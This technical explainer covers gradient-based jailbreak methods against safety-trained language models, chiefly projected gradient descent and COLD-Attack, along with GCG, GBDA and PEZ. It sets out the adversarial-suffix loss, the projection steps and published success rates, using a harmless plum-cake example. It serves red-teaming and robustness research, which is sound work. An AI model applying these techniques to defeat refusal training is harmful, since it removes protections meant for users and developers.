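# Gradient-Based Jailbreaks of Language Models: Projected Gradient Descent and COLD-Attack

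## Searching for a jailbreak as an optimisation problem

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, often by giving the model a role to play or a cover story. In a gradient-based jailbreak, the attacker has a copy of the model, computes how small changes to the prompt would shift the model's reply, and uses the results to guide a search for a prompt that works.

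Two such methods appeared in February 2024. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers, to text. Their search accepts any tokens that jailbreak the model. *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also requires the text to be fluent and to meet any other constraints the attacker sets. Both searches start from a problem that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) posed in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which introduced the Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack.

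### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores a vector of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and does all its computation on these vectors. A one-hot encoding represents a token as a vector with a 1 in that token's position and zeros elsewhere. In a toy vocabulary of five tokens (tea, cake, cup, plum, the), "cake" is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the embedding of "cake", so the model can take one-hot vectors as input without changing its behaviour.

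Given some text, the model produces a logit, or unnormalised score, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Cross-entropy measures how badly those probabilities match a desired outcome. When the desired outcome is a single token, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Averaging this over a text and taking the exponential gives the perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the model. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to an even choice among 50 tokens at every position, and gibberish has a far higher perplexity than that.

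A language model pretrained on internet text continues whatever text it is given, harmful or not. Developers then fine-tune it on instructions paired with suitable answers, and on human judgements of which replies are better, until it declines certain requests. Zou and colleagues regard this refusal training as an after-the-fact repair to a model that can already generate the unwanted material. On that view, a jailbreak only has to raise the probability of outputs that the training made less likely.

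Computing gradients requires white-box access, which means having the model's weights. Someone with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies. Geisler and colleagues assume white-box access throughout and did not test public assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude.

Researchers usually measure attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which they count the attack as successful. For AdvBench, their own collection of harmful requests, Zou and colleagues define success as a reasonable attempt by the model to do what the request asks, which may take a human to judge. The appendix of *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) gives a mechanical rule from the same work, under which an attack succeeds if the reply contains none of 29 listed phrases. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "Hello!" and "illegal".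 The rule can therefore count nonsense as a success, and it counts a reply that complies but mentions that the act is illegal as a refusal. Geisler and colleagues match phrases in this way. In the COLD-Attack paper, Guo and colleagues report both a phrase-matching figure and a stricter one based on GPT-4's judgement of whether the reply fulfils the request.

### The loss and the size of the search

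Take a harmless stand-in: a developer has trained a model to refuse recipes for plum cake. The attacker leaves the request for the recipe as it is and adds a stretch of free tokens, which the search may choose at will. Call the fixed text r and the free tokens s. The target response t is an affirmative opening, for instance "Sure, here is a recipe for plum cake". The search then tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

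L(s) = −log p(t | r, s)

Here p(t | r, s) is the probability that the model, having read r and s, begins its reply with exactly t. It is a product, because each token of the target depends on those before it. For a target of three tokens,

p(t | r, s) = p(t₁ | r, s) × p(t₂ | r, s, t₁) × p(t₃ | r, s, t₁, t₂)

Suppose the three factors are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so their product is 0.04 and the loss is 3.22, using natural logarithms. If a better choice of free tokens raises the first factor from 0.1 to 0.6, the product becomes 0.24 and the loss falls to 1.43. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to begin with the target.

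The attacker wants the whole answer but optimises only for its opening. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) explain that judging a full answer would require the model to write it out token by token, and the gradient would then have to run back through every step. A fixed opening needs only one forward pass, a single run of the network over the request, the free tokens and the target together. Zou and colleagues add that prescribing one full answer would exclude many others that would serve as well, and would tie the attack to a single request. Both groups found that a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

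The target also repeats the subject of the request, which keeps the reply on that subject. If the target were only the word "Sure", the search could succeed with free tokens that cancel the request and ask for a joke. The opening is still a stand-in for what the attacker wants, and later researchers found weaknesses in it and changed it.

There are too many possible sequences to try them all. With 20 free tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Falcon, one of the models that Geisler and colleagues attacked, has a vocabulary of about 65,000, which raises the count to roughly 10⁹⁶. Even just one step of trying every possible single-token change takes 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 runs of the model, and a search needs hundreds of such steps.

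### Where the changed text sits

A chat application wraps the user's message in a template, with a system message of general instructions before it and a marker that opens the model's turn after it. In PGD, as Geisler and colleagues present it, the system message and the request stay fixed, and the free tokens come after the request, forming an adversarial suffix. Descriptions of these attacks sometimes say that they perturb the start of a prompt, which this version of PGD does not do. The confusion probably arises because the attacker fixes the opening of the model's reply.

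COLD-Attack can modify a prompt in three ways. It can add a suffix that continues the request in fluent language. It can reword the entire request, which leaves no separate attack text for a defender to remove. It can also write a bridge between the request and a later instruction, such as one about the style of the answer, so that the whole prompt reads as one continuous text.

Mathematically, the free tokens can go anywhere in the input. Zou and colleagues define them as an arbitrary set of positions, and the same loss works if they come before the request. Carlini and colleagues tested attacks that tried to make a model emit one to three chosen toxic tokens, using up to 30 free tokens placed either before or after a user's question. ARCA, the strongest text attack they tested, succeeded in 61% of cases on LLaMA with the tokens after the question and 2% with the tokens before it. LLaMA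 had no safety training in this test. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with some safety training, the rates were 8% and 6%, too low for position to make a visible difference. Placing the tokens closer to the reply clearly helped on LLaMA, which is a reason to prefer suffixes, but this evidence comes from one older attack and very short targets.

### From images to text

Using a network's own gradients to attack it began in image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a correctly classified picture x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that made the network label x + r as l. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label, keeping every pixel within its legal range. This worked for every picture they tried, with changes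 that a person could hardly see. The altered pictures also fooled other networks some of the time. Among small networks for reading handwritten digits, a second network misread between 2% and 87% of the pictures made for another. This is the earliest case of transfer, in which an attack found on one model succeeds against a different model.

Faster methods followed. The fast gradient sign method takes a single gradient step of limited size and, as the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes, puts speed ahead of a high success rate. PGD, which became the default test for image models, takes many steps and after each one projects the picture back to the nearest point within the permitted range of changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry and colleagues, used PGD inside training. PGD changes the pictures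 to raise the network's loss, and training then changes the weights to lower it. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) recounts their claim that PGD was a "universal" adversary, because a network trained to withstand it would withstand a wide range of other attacks.

Text does not allow the same procedure, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the input. A pixel can move from 0.50 to 0.51, but a prompt can only change by whole tokens, such as from "tea" to "cake", with no values in between.

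Carlini and colleagues produced evidence that this was the main obstacle. They ran ordinary image PGD against models that accept pictures as well as text, and every model produced the chosen toxic output in 100% of cases. One of these models, Mini GPT-4, contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged, and text attacks on Vicuna had barely worked. The same safety-trained model was therefore vulnerable once the attacker controlled an input that could vary smoothly, and they conjectured that a better text search would succeed too.

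### GBDA, PEZ and GCG

Researchers had by then found several ways around the gaps between tokens.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, by Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), introduced the Gradient-based Distributional Attack, or GBDA (this is a different Guo from the COLD-Attack paper's). GBDA relaxes the problem by letting each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens, so that gradient descent can apply. If a position is 70% "cake" and 30% "plum", the model receives 0.7 times the embedding of "cake" plus 0.3 times that of "plum". GBDA keeps an adjustable score for each token at each position. At every step it adds random noise to the scores and passes them through a softmax whose temperature controls how sharp the mixture is. This construction is called the Gumbel-softmax. GBDA then runs the model on the sampled mixtures and uses the gradient of the loss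 to adjust the scores. At the end it draws actual tokens from the learned probabilities and tests them, drawing again if they fail.

The method was built to fool text classifiers, and on a news-sorting task it cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 95.1% to 2.5%. It could also penalise unlikely text to keep the result fluent, an idea that COLD-Attack later took much further with its energy functions.

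PEZ avoids feeding mixtures to the model. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* to find useful prompts, such as a short text that makes an image generator imitate a given picture, and not for jailbreaks. PEZ stores one adjustable vector for each position. At every step it rounds each vector to the nearest real token embedding, computes the gradient at the rounded point, and applies that gradient to the unrounded vector. Small steps can thus add up until the vector rounds to a new token. Earlier methods rounded after each step and discarded the remainder, and Wen and colleagues observed that such searches can get stuck when the nearest tokens are far apart. Rounding only once, at the end, strongly degrades a prompt that worked in continuous form.

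GCG searches only over sequences of real tokens. It starts from some sequence and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every free position. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary were placed there. GCG shortlists the most promising tokens at each position, randomly samples single-token swaps from the shortlists, and runs the model on each resulting sequence. It keeps the swap with the lowest measured loss and repeats the process. An older method, AutoPrompt, is almost the same, but it chooses one position in advance and tries swaps only there.

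Zou and colleagues compared the four methods with 20 free tokens and 500 steps each. For PEZ and GBDA, they ran 16 attempts in parallel and took the best. The two tasks were to make the model output a given harmful string word for word and to make it attempt a harmful request.

| Method | Vicuna 7B, exact string | Vicuna 7B, request | Llama 2 7B Chat, exact string | Llama 2 7B Chat, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
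| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

### Why GBDA and PEZ failed

GBDA's low scores are little evidence that safety training had made the models robust, because GBDA also misses most known solutions on a model without safety training. Carlini and colleagues had already shown this with a set of puzzles. They used brute force to find short token sequences that made GPT-2, a small model with no safety training, produce a particular very unlikely next token. They then tested whether the attacks could find such a sequence. GBDA solved 3.1% of the puzzles, and 9.5% when it had ten times as many free tokens.

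GBDA can fail when it converts mixtures of tokens into actual tokens. The search lowers the loss for the mixtures, which nobody can type, and Guo and colleagues themselves warned in 2021 that the final samples may fail even when the search has gone well. Geisler and colleagues identify a more specific fault. At a low temperature, each noisy sample looks almost like a single token, but nothing pushes the underlying learned probabilities to settle on one. They can stay spread over many tokens, so the sequence drawn at the end depends partly on chance. This may matter little against a classifier, because the attack only has to change one label and can draw again. But a jailbreak has to make a whole phrase likely in a model trained to say something else, and far fewer sequences are likely to do that.

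PEZ has no such gap, since the model receives only real tokens, but its gradient can be misleading. Suppose two tokens sit at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and the stored value is 0.1. PEZ rounds the value to 0, computes the slope of the loss there, and moves the stored value a little. The rounded input stays the same until the stored value passes 0.5, and so does the gradient. PEZ therefore moves to the next token using only the slope at 0, and computes the loss at 1 only after it has switched. With thousands of tokens in a space of many dimensions, that slope is often a poor predictor of the loss at another token. GCG also uses a local slope, but only to shortlist candidates. It then tests candidates by their exact loss, which filters out bad ones and probably explains most of its lead.

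GBDA looks more effective in other measurements, but an ASR on Vicuna means little without the success rate for the same requests with nothing added. Geisler and colleagues report an ASR of 40% for GBDA on Vicuna after 60 seconds, although the same paper describes it as virtually unable to fool aligned models. For the COLD-Attack paper, Guo and colleagues tested 50 AdvBench requests on a slightly later Vicuna. With nothing added, the requests succeeded 48% of the time by phrase matching and 30% by GPT-4's judgement. With a GBDA suffix the figures were 20% and 8%, and with a PEZ suffix 28% and 6%, so both attacks did worse than no attack on this model. On Llama 2, which had gone through more deliberate safety training, the bare requests succeeded 4% of the time by either measure, and both methods reached 8% by GPT-4's judgement, a gain of two requests out of 50.

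GCG is reliable but needs a lot of computation, because it runs the model once for every candidate swap. Zou and colleagues used 512 candidates per step, so 500 steps would take 256,000 runs for one prompt. Geisler and colleagues estimate that attacks of this type typically need more than 100,000. PGD and COLD-Attack both return to continuous search to reduce this computation. PGD keeps GBDA's mixtures and adds projections that force each mixture towards a single token. COLD-Attack adjusts logits using its energy functions and converts them into text only once, at the end.

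## How projected gradient descent searches over tokens

GBDA derives its mixtures of tokens from stored scores. PGD stores the mixtures themselves and adjusts them directly. Geisler and colleagues repeat the following loop:

1. Run the model on the current mixtures and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Move every mixture a short way against the gradient.
3. Project each mixture onto the probability simplex, the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1.
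4. If a mixture is still too spread out, push it towards a single token.
5. Take the heaviest token at each position and run the model on the resulting prompt.
6. Store that prompt if its loss is the lowest so far.

At the end, the search returns the stored prompt and discards the mixtures.

### The relaxed prompt and the gradient step

A prompt of L tokens can be written as a matrix X with L rows and one column for each token in the vocabulary T. In an ordinary prompt every row is one-hot. The relaxation allows fractions:

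X ∈ [0, 1]^(L × |T|), where each row sums to 1

With 20 free tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the search adjusts 640,000 numbers. The rows for the request and the system message are one-hot and stay fixed.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens: tea, cake and plum. The simplex is then a triangle with one token at each corner and the even mixture in the middle. Suppose that the only free position holds (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which is half "tea", and that the gradient of the loss there is (0.2, −0.8, 0.6). The −0.8 means that the loss falls as the weight on "cake" grows, at a rate of 0.8 per unit of weight. More "tea" or "plum" would raise it. With a step size of 0.5, the update is

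(0.5, 0.3, 0.2) − 0.5 × (0.2, −0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 0.7, −0.1)

These numbers still sum to 1 only because the entries of this gradient happen to sum to zero. The weight on "plum" is negative, so the vector is now outside the triangle and is no longer a mixture.

Geisler and colleagues use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each step using averages of recent gradients. This changes the size and direction of each step but not the projections that follow.

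### The simplex projection

The first correction replaces the updated vector s with the nearest point p on the simplex. It minimises the squared distance

(p₁ − s₁)² + (p₂ − s₂)² + (p₃ − s₃)²

subject to the entries of p being non-negative and summing to 1.

The solution follows from moving a tiny amount of weight between two entries, which leaves the sum unchanged. Suppose that entries i and j are both positive at the nearest point. If moving weight from j to i, or from i to j, shortened the distance, the point would not be the nearest one. This can only hold if sᵢ − pᵢ equals sⱼ − pⱼ, so the projection lowers all the surviving entries by the same amount, ψ. An entry that ends at zero can only gain weight, and gaining weight must not help, which requires sᵢ to be at most ψ. Together these conditions give

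pᵢ = max(sᵢ − ψ, 0)

If ρ entries survive, they must sum to 1 after each has lost ψ, so

ψ = (sum of the ρ largest entries of s − 1) / ρ

To find ρ, sort the entries from largest to smallest and go down the list. Entry number i survives if it is larger than the ψ that the first i entries would give. In the example the sorted entries are 0.7, 0.4 and −0.1. The first gives ψ = −0.3, and 0.7 is larger. The first two give ψ = (1.1 − 1)/2 = 0.05, and 0.4 is larger. All three give ψ = 0, and −0.1 is smaller, so "plum" drops out. Subtracting 0.05 from the other two gives

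(0.35, 0.65, 0)

Geisler and colleagues take this procedure from earlier work by Duchi and others. Sorting is its slowest step, and the computing time for each position grows only slightly faster than the vocabulary size.

The projection also sets weak tokens to exactly zero, which a softmax cannot do. A softmax of (0.4, 0.7, −0.1) would give about (0.34, 0.46, 0.21), leaving "plum" with a fifth of the weight. Across a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, many small weights could add up to a large part of the mixture. In Geisler and colleagues' plot for one prompt on Falcon 7B Instruct, the number of tokens with nonzero weight after both projections fell from about 65,000 to about 10 per position.

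### The entropy projection

A mixture of 35% "tea" and 65% "cake" is still something that nobody can type. The second correction pushes such mixtures towards a corner of the simplex. It measures spread by the Gini index, which is the Tsallis entropy with its parameter q set to 2:

S(p) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … )

The index is 0 for a single token. For an even mixture of k tokens, it is 1 − 1/k, the highest value k tokens can reach. For (0.35, 0.65, 0), it is 1 − 0.1225 − 0.4225 = 0.455, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two tokens.

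The squares in this formula also give the squared distance from the origin, so all vectors with the same Gini index lie on a sphere. Let c be the even mixture of the k tokens that still have weight, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0). For any mixture p of the same tokens, the line from c to p is at right angles to the line from the origin to c, because both c and p have entries that sum to 1. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

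p₁² + p₂² + … = 1/k + (distance from c to p)²

To reach a target index S, the left side must equal 1 − S. The mixture therefore has to lie at a distance R from c, where

R = √(1 − S − 1/k)

The projection keeps the direction from c to the current mixture s and changes only the distance:

new mixture = c + (R / distance from c to s) × (s − c)

With a target of 0.32, R is √(1 − 0.32 − 0.5) = √0.18, or about 0.424. The current mixture differs from c by (−0.15, 0.15, 0), a distance of about 0.212. The projection has to double that distance, and the result is

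(0.5, 0.5, 0) + 2 × (−0.15, 0.15, 0) = (0.2, 0.8, 0)

Its Gini index is 1 − 0.04 − 0.64 = 0.32, as required.

With more than two tokens, the outward push can make an entry negative. For example, with (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and a target of 0.20, the formula gives about (−0.017, 0.133, 0.884), which is outside the simplex. PGD then repeats the simplex projection and gets about (0, 0.124, 0.876), with an index of about 0.22, slightly above the target. Geisler and colleagues accept that a single pass may miss the target, because the search repeats the procedure at every step and eventually reaches it. They tried more elaborate versions and found no improvement.

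The entropy projection never changes which token has the most weight, because it preserves the order of the weights as it stretches them all away from the same even mixture. In the example, "cake" has the most weight both before and after the projection. The projection affects the next step, when the model computes the gradient at a point closer to real text. The gradient there should better predict the effect of real tokens.

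### Two misprints in the pseudocode

The pseudocode in the 2024 paper differs from this derivation in two places. One is the simplex projection, where a misplaced bracket makes the threshold the average of the ρ largest entries, minus 1. Instead, 1 should be subtracted from their sum before dividing by ρ. In the worked example, the printed formula gives ψ = 0.55 − 1 = −0.45 and the weights (0.85, 1.15, 0.35), which sum to 2.35 rather than 1. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) prints the correct formula in an appendix.

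The other error is a reversed inequality in the test that decides whether to apply the entropy projection. As printed, the algorithm leaves a mixture unchanged if R is at least as large as the mixture's distance from c. In the example, R is 0.424 and the distance is 0.212, so the algorithm would return (0.35, 0.65, 0) unchanged, although its index is above the target. The algorithm would change only mixtures that are already more concentrated than the target, and would spread them out. For instance, (0.05, 0.95, 0) would become (0.2, 0.8, 0).

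The 2025 appendix has the same inequality, but its text describes the projection as a way to keep the relaxed prompt close to a one-hot matrix, which only the reversed inequality would do. The printed inequality is therefore most likely a misprint, although the pseudocode doesn't show which version the experiments used.

The mistake affects people who follow the paper. The code in a personal blog post, *On Implementing Projected Gradient Descent to Attack LLMs*, uses the correct simplex threshold but keeps the inequality as printed, so its entropy projection can only spread mixtures out or leave them unchanged. The mixtures still narrowed towards single tokens during the search, so the gradient steps and the simplex projection must have narrowed them.

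### Letting the length vary

A fixed number of free tokens may be too many or too few, so PGD can also give each position i a presence value mᵢ between 0 and 1 and adjust these values by gradient descent along with the mixtures.

The presence values act on attention, the part of the network that passes information between positions. For each position i, attention computes a score for every position j up to and including i, and a softmax turns these scores into weights. PGD adds log mᵢ + log mⱼ to each score. The softmax takes exponentials, so this multiplies the term for position j by mᵢ × mⱼ. The factor mᵢ is the same in every term, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the total, leaving only the factor mⱼ.

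Suppose a position attends to two tokens with equal scores, so each has a weight of 1/2. If one token has a presence of 0.5, its weight becomes 1/3 and the other's becomes 2/3. At a presence of 0, the logarithm of the presence is minus infinity, and the token disappears from the computation. The search can therefore add or remove a token gradually. After each update, the search clips presence values to the range from 0 to 1 and relaxes the entropy requirement for tokens that are mostly absent.

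The mask requires changes to each model's internal code. Geisler and colleagues avoided this in their 2025 experiments by keeping the length fixed, so these later PGD results do not depend on the mask.

### From mixtures back to a prompt

At every step, PGD rounds the prompt by taking the token with the largest weight in each row, an operation called argmax. In the example, the rounded token changes from "tea" to "cake". Based on the gradient at the start, switching completely to "cake" would lower the loss by 0.78, but this estimate is reliable only for small changes. PGD therefore runs the model again on the rounded prompt to measure the real loss.

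PGD tests a real prompt at every step and keeps the best one, whereas GBDA tests real tokens only at the end of its search. A poor match between the mixtures and real tokens can still waste many steps, but it cannot make the final prompt look better than it is. If the search goes too long without an improvement, PGD restarts from the best prompt so far.

A PGD step adjusts every row of the matrix, but the rounded prompt may stay the same or change in several tokens at once, whereas a GCG step always changes exactly one token. Geisler and colleagues report that PGD sometimes needs many iterations to find a better prompt, and that a low loss is much harder to reach with actual tokens than with mixtures.

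Even a sequence of real tokens may be impossible to send to a model, because people send text, which a program called the tokeniser then splits into tokens. Suppose the search selects "cup" followed by "cake". These decode to "cupcake", and if the vocabulary contains "cupcake" as one token, the tokeniser may encode the text as that token instead. The model then receives a different input from the one the search tested, and the loss may be higher.

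In the 2024 pseudocode, the conversion to discrete tokens ends with the argmax. In 2025, Geisler and colleagues decoded the argmax tokens to text, encoded the text again, and measured the loss on the resulting tokens. GCG usually discards candidates whose tokens change when they are decoded and re-encoded.

Merges can also happen where two pieces of text meet, as when the request ends in "cup" and the suffix begins with "cake". *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a testing toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, where most of the PGD team worked, checks whether the whole conversation stays the same after decoding and encoding. Earlier programs checked only the suffix by itself. In 3,000 runs of GCG, which produced 750,000 candidate prompts, the full check caught 2% more impossible sequences than the existing filters, and 94% of the runs contained at least one. Together with other corrections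 to the handling of tokens, it raised GCG's ASR by up to 28% on some models. Any search over tokens has the same problem, and published differences between two attacks are often smaller than 28%.

### The 2024 experiment

Geisler and colleagues presented PGD as a poster at a workshop of ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference. They drew 100 requests at random from AdvBench and used them to attack Vicuna 1.3 7B, Falcon 7B and Falcon 7B Instruct. Each run used one A100 graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. They tracked how the loss on the target response and the probability of producing it exactly changed over time.

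The paper reports an attack success rate only for Vicuna. After 60 seconds per request, PGD had succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. PGD ran 28.2 iterations a second, GCG 0.3 and GBDA 29.3. From these results and the curves over time, the paper concludes that PGD is as effective as GCG with up to one order of magnitude less computation.

The success rates support the first half of that conclusion. The gap between 87% and 83% is four requests out of 100, and chance alone would produce a gap of about five (one standard error). PGD and GCG therefore perform about equally well on this model, and both do much better than GBDA. All three rates come from phrase matching, which is easy to satisfy on Vicuna.

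The iteration rates are a much weaker guide to speed. PGD attacked 25 requests at once, and the paper divides the time by 25, so a figure of 60 seconds per request means the batch ran for 25 minutes. If the iteration rate is averaged the same way, the whole batch advanced by only about 1.1 steps a second. Time per request is the right measure for testing a model on thousands of requests. A single request would take longer than the figure suggests, because a batch of one leaves much of the processor idle.

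An iteration also involves different work in each method. GCG tests many swaps in parallel for one request. Limited memory forced Geisler and colleagues to use a GCG batch size of 256 on Vicuna and 160 on the Falcon models, where Zou and colleagues had tested 512 candidates per step. If the batch size is the number of swaps tested, GCG's 0.3 iterations a second amount to about 78 forward passes a second. A PGD iteration needs one forward pass for the mixtures, a gradient computation equivalent to roughly two more, and another pass for the rounded prompt. At 28.2 iterations a second, that is about 113 forward passes a second. The processor was therefore doing a similar amount of work in both cases, although the iteration rates differ by a factor of 94. If PGD needs only a tenth of the computation, it must gain more from each forward pass.

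The tuning also favoured PGD. Geisler and colleagues tried 128 random configurations of PGD, and a similar number for GBDA, on Vicuna with 50 of the requests, but they describe no such search for GCG. The ASR figures come from Vicuna too, and the tuning requests seem to be half of the test set. The Falcon results are a better check, since PGD ran there with settings chosen on another model.

### Which part of PGD helps

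According to the abstract, "carefully controlling the error introduced by the continuous relaxation" greatly improves gradient attacks. Geisler and colleagues tested what the variable length and the entropy projection contribute by removing them and measuring the mean loss on Vicuna.

| Variable length | Entropy projection | Mean loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.092 | 0.014 |
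| Yes | No | 0.085 | 0.010 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.078 | 0.009 |

Adding the entropy projection lowers the loss by 0.007, with a standard error of about 0.013 if the two measurements are independent. Even the difference between the first and last rows, 0.014, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.017. If every row used the same requests, comparing the results request by request could be more precise, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. It also has no row for the entropy projection with a fixed length.

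The differences would be small even if they were real. Under the paper's conversion, a loss of 0.092 corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the target response, and a loss of 0.078 to about 92.5%. The search already came close to the maximum probability without either addition, so this test could not have shown a large benefit. The entropy projection might help more on a model that is harder to attack, which would be worth testing. If the experiments used the inequality as printed, the projection would not have worked as intended, and we would expect a weak effect.

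In discussing these results, Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the gain over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. This fits the abstract if "controlling the error" includes the simplex projection, which alone removes most tokens from each mixture. The ablation does not show a separate benefit from the entropy projection, the part the paper presents as new.

### Later measurements

Later comparisons used other models and stricter judges of success. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025), Biswas, Nishino and colleagues used PGD as a baseline for an attack based on exponentiated gradient descent. No public code for PGD existed, so they wrote their own version. They took 50 requests from each of four datasets and counted an attack as successful only if two automatic judges both rated the reply harmful. They ran every method for the same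 number of steps.

The 2025 paper by Geisler and colleagues is mainly about a new objective, but it also reports results for PGD and GCG with the usual affirmative target. They tested both on 200 requests from the standard HarmBench collection and gave a judge up to 512 tokens of each reply. PGD ran for 5,000 steps and GCG for 500.

| Model | PGD, equal steps | GCG, equal steps | PGD, 5,000 steps | GCG, 500 steps |
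|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 13.5% | 17% | 32% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 87% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 49.5% | – | – |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 25% | 47.5% | – | – |
| MPT 7B Chat | 24.5% | 43% | – | – |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | – | – | 56% | 57% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | – | – | 54% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | – | – | 57% | 35% |

Only numbers from the same experiment can be compared. On Vicuna 1.5, GCG scores 25.5% in one experiment and 86% in the other, which shows how much the score depends on the requests and the judges.

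With equal steps, GCG does clearly better on Falcon and MPT, and the two are close on Mistral and Vicuna. PGD's small lead on Vicuna disappeared when Biswas and colleagues required a higher harmfulness score, which lowered PGD's success rate to 18.5% and GCG's to 21%. But equal steps give GCG far more computation, since each of its steps tests hundreds of prompts. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), which extends the study and repeats the same success rates, reports that GCG took substantially longer than every other method. These results are therefore compatible with PGD being faster, but they contradict a general claim that PGD is as effective as GCG for the same number of steps.

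The reimplementation may also have been weaker than the original. Its step size was much smaller than the one Geisler and colleagues listed in 2025, and Biswas and colleagues found that the relaxation error was "still large" despite the entropy projection. Copying the printed inequality literally would have that effect, although a correct projection can leave an error too.

In the 2025 experiments by Geisler and colleagues, PGD used about a thirteenth of the computation that GCG did. GCG ran at its usual setting, which takes about 256,000 forward passes per request. By the same rough count as before, 5,000 steps of PGD are equivalent to about 20,000 forward passes. PGD matched GCG on Vicuna and the smaller Gemma, did better on Llama 3 and did worse on Llama 2. GCG did nine points better on the larger Gemma, but with 200 requests that gap could be chance.

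Two differences in the set-up favoured PGD. It could change 50 tokens, half before the request and half after it, while GCG had a 20-token suffix. When a PGD search stalled, it could also restart from a prompt that had worked for another request in the same batch, whereas GCG attacked each request separately. PGD's large lead on Llama 3 may therefore be partly due to the extra tokens and shared prompts.

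*Claudini* (2026), a study of AI agents that design new attacks, provides the cleanest comparison of the search methods themselves. It ran 33 earlier methods as baselines, all with the same amount of computation and number of free tokens. The task was to make a model output ten random tokens. There was no request for the model to refuse, so the task tests how well a method searches, and safety training has little effect on the result. Averaged over five models, the loss was 4.44 for PGD, 4.43 for GCG and about 11.0 for GBDA.

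PGD had the lower loss on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B, GCG had the lower loss on Gemma 7B, and the two were almost equal on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The large gap between PGD and GBDA confirms the main finding of 2024 on different models and a different task. The tie with GCG is harder to reconcile with a tenfold gain in efficiency. The larger compute budget may explain part of the difference. It allows roughly 290,000 forward passes for a model with 7 billion parameters, while GCG had time for fewer than 5,000 in the 60 seconds of the 2024 test. PGD may improve faster at first, and GCG may catch up when it runs for longer.

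Tuning changed the ranking of the methods. *Claudini* automatically tuned each of the 25 best methods for 100 rounds on Qwen 2.5 7B, then tested the 12 best results on new targets. Tuned GCG reached a loss of 3.26. PGD was among the 25 methods but not the final 12, so it apparently gained less from tuning. *Claudini* also warns that comparing a new method with untuned baselines can exaggerate its advantage, and PGD's 2024 comparison with GCG seems to have used an untuned baseline. However, *Claudini* had removed PGD's extra weight on the first token of the target. That weight helps when the first word of a reply decides whether the model complies, but it is no use with random tokens.

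These measurements come mostly from models released in 2023 and 2024 with no more than 8 billion parameters. *Claudini* tested attacks on a newer model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025 to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The attacks had to make it classify harmful requests as safe. PGD was one of the 33 earlier methods tested. The best of them, which was derived from GCG, succeeded on 47.5% of 40 requests, so PGD's success rate was no higher than that.

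## Later changes to the objective and the update step

PGD lowers the loss on a fixed target response and uses two projections to keep its mixtures usable. Later work changed both parts. Scoring the model's whole reply, instead of the probability of a fixed opening, raised success rates on most models but made each step require far more computation. Exponentiated gradient descent replaces the gradient step and the simplex projection with a multiplication. It beat PGD in its authors' tests, but they may have used a weak implementation of PGD.

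### Why the affirmative opening is a poor target

The usual loss measures only how likely the model is to begin its reply with certain words. In their 2025 paper, Geisler and colleagues describe an attack on Gemma 1.1 7B in which GCG raised the probability of the target response above 60%, but the model then completed its reply harmlessly. A model can also comply without starting with those words. In some of their successful attacks, the model refuses in its first sentences and provides the answer later.

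For the model that refuses to give recipes for plum cake, the search might find two suffixes. With suffix A, the model begins "Sure, here is a recipe for plum cake" in 60% of its replies, but it gives a recipe in only a tenth of those and in none of the others. With suffix B, the model uses that opening in 5% of its replies but gives a recipe in 40%, mostly after a different opening. The loss is 0.51 for A and 3.00 for B, so the search keeps A, even though A produces a recipe in only 6% of replies, compared with 40% for B.

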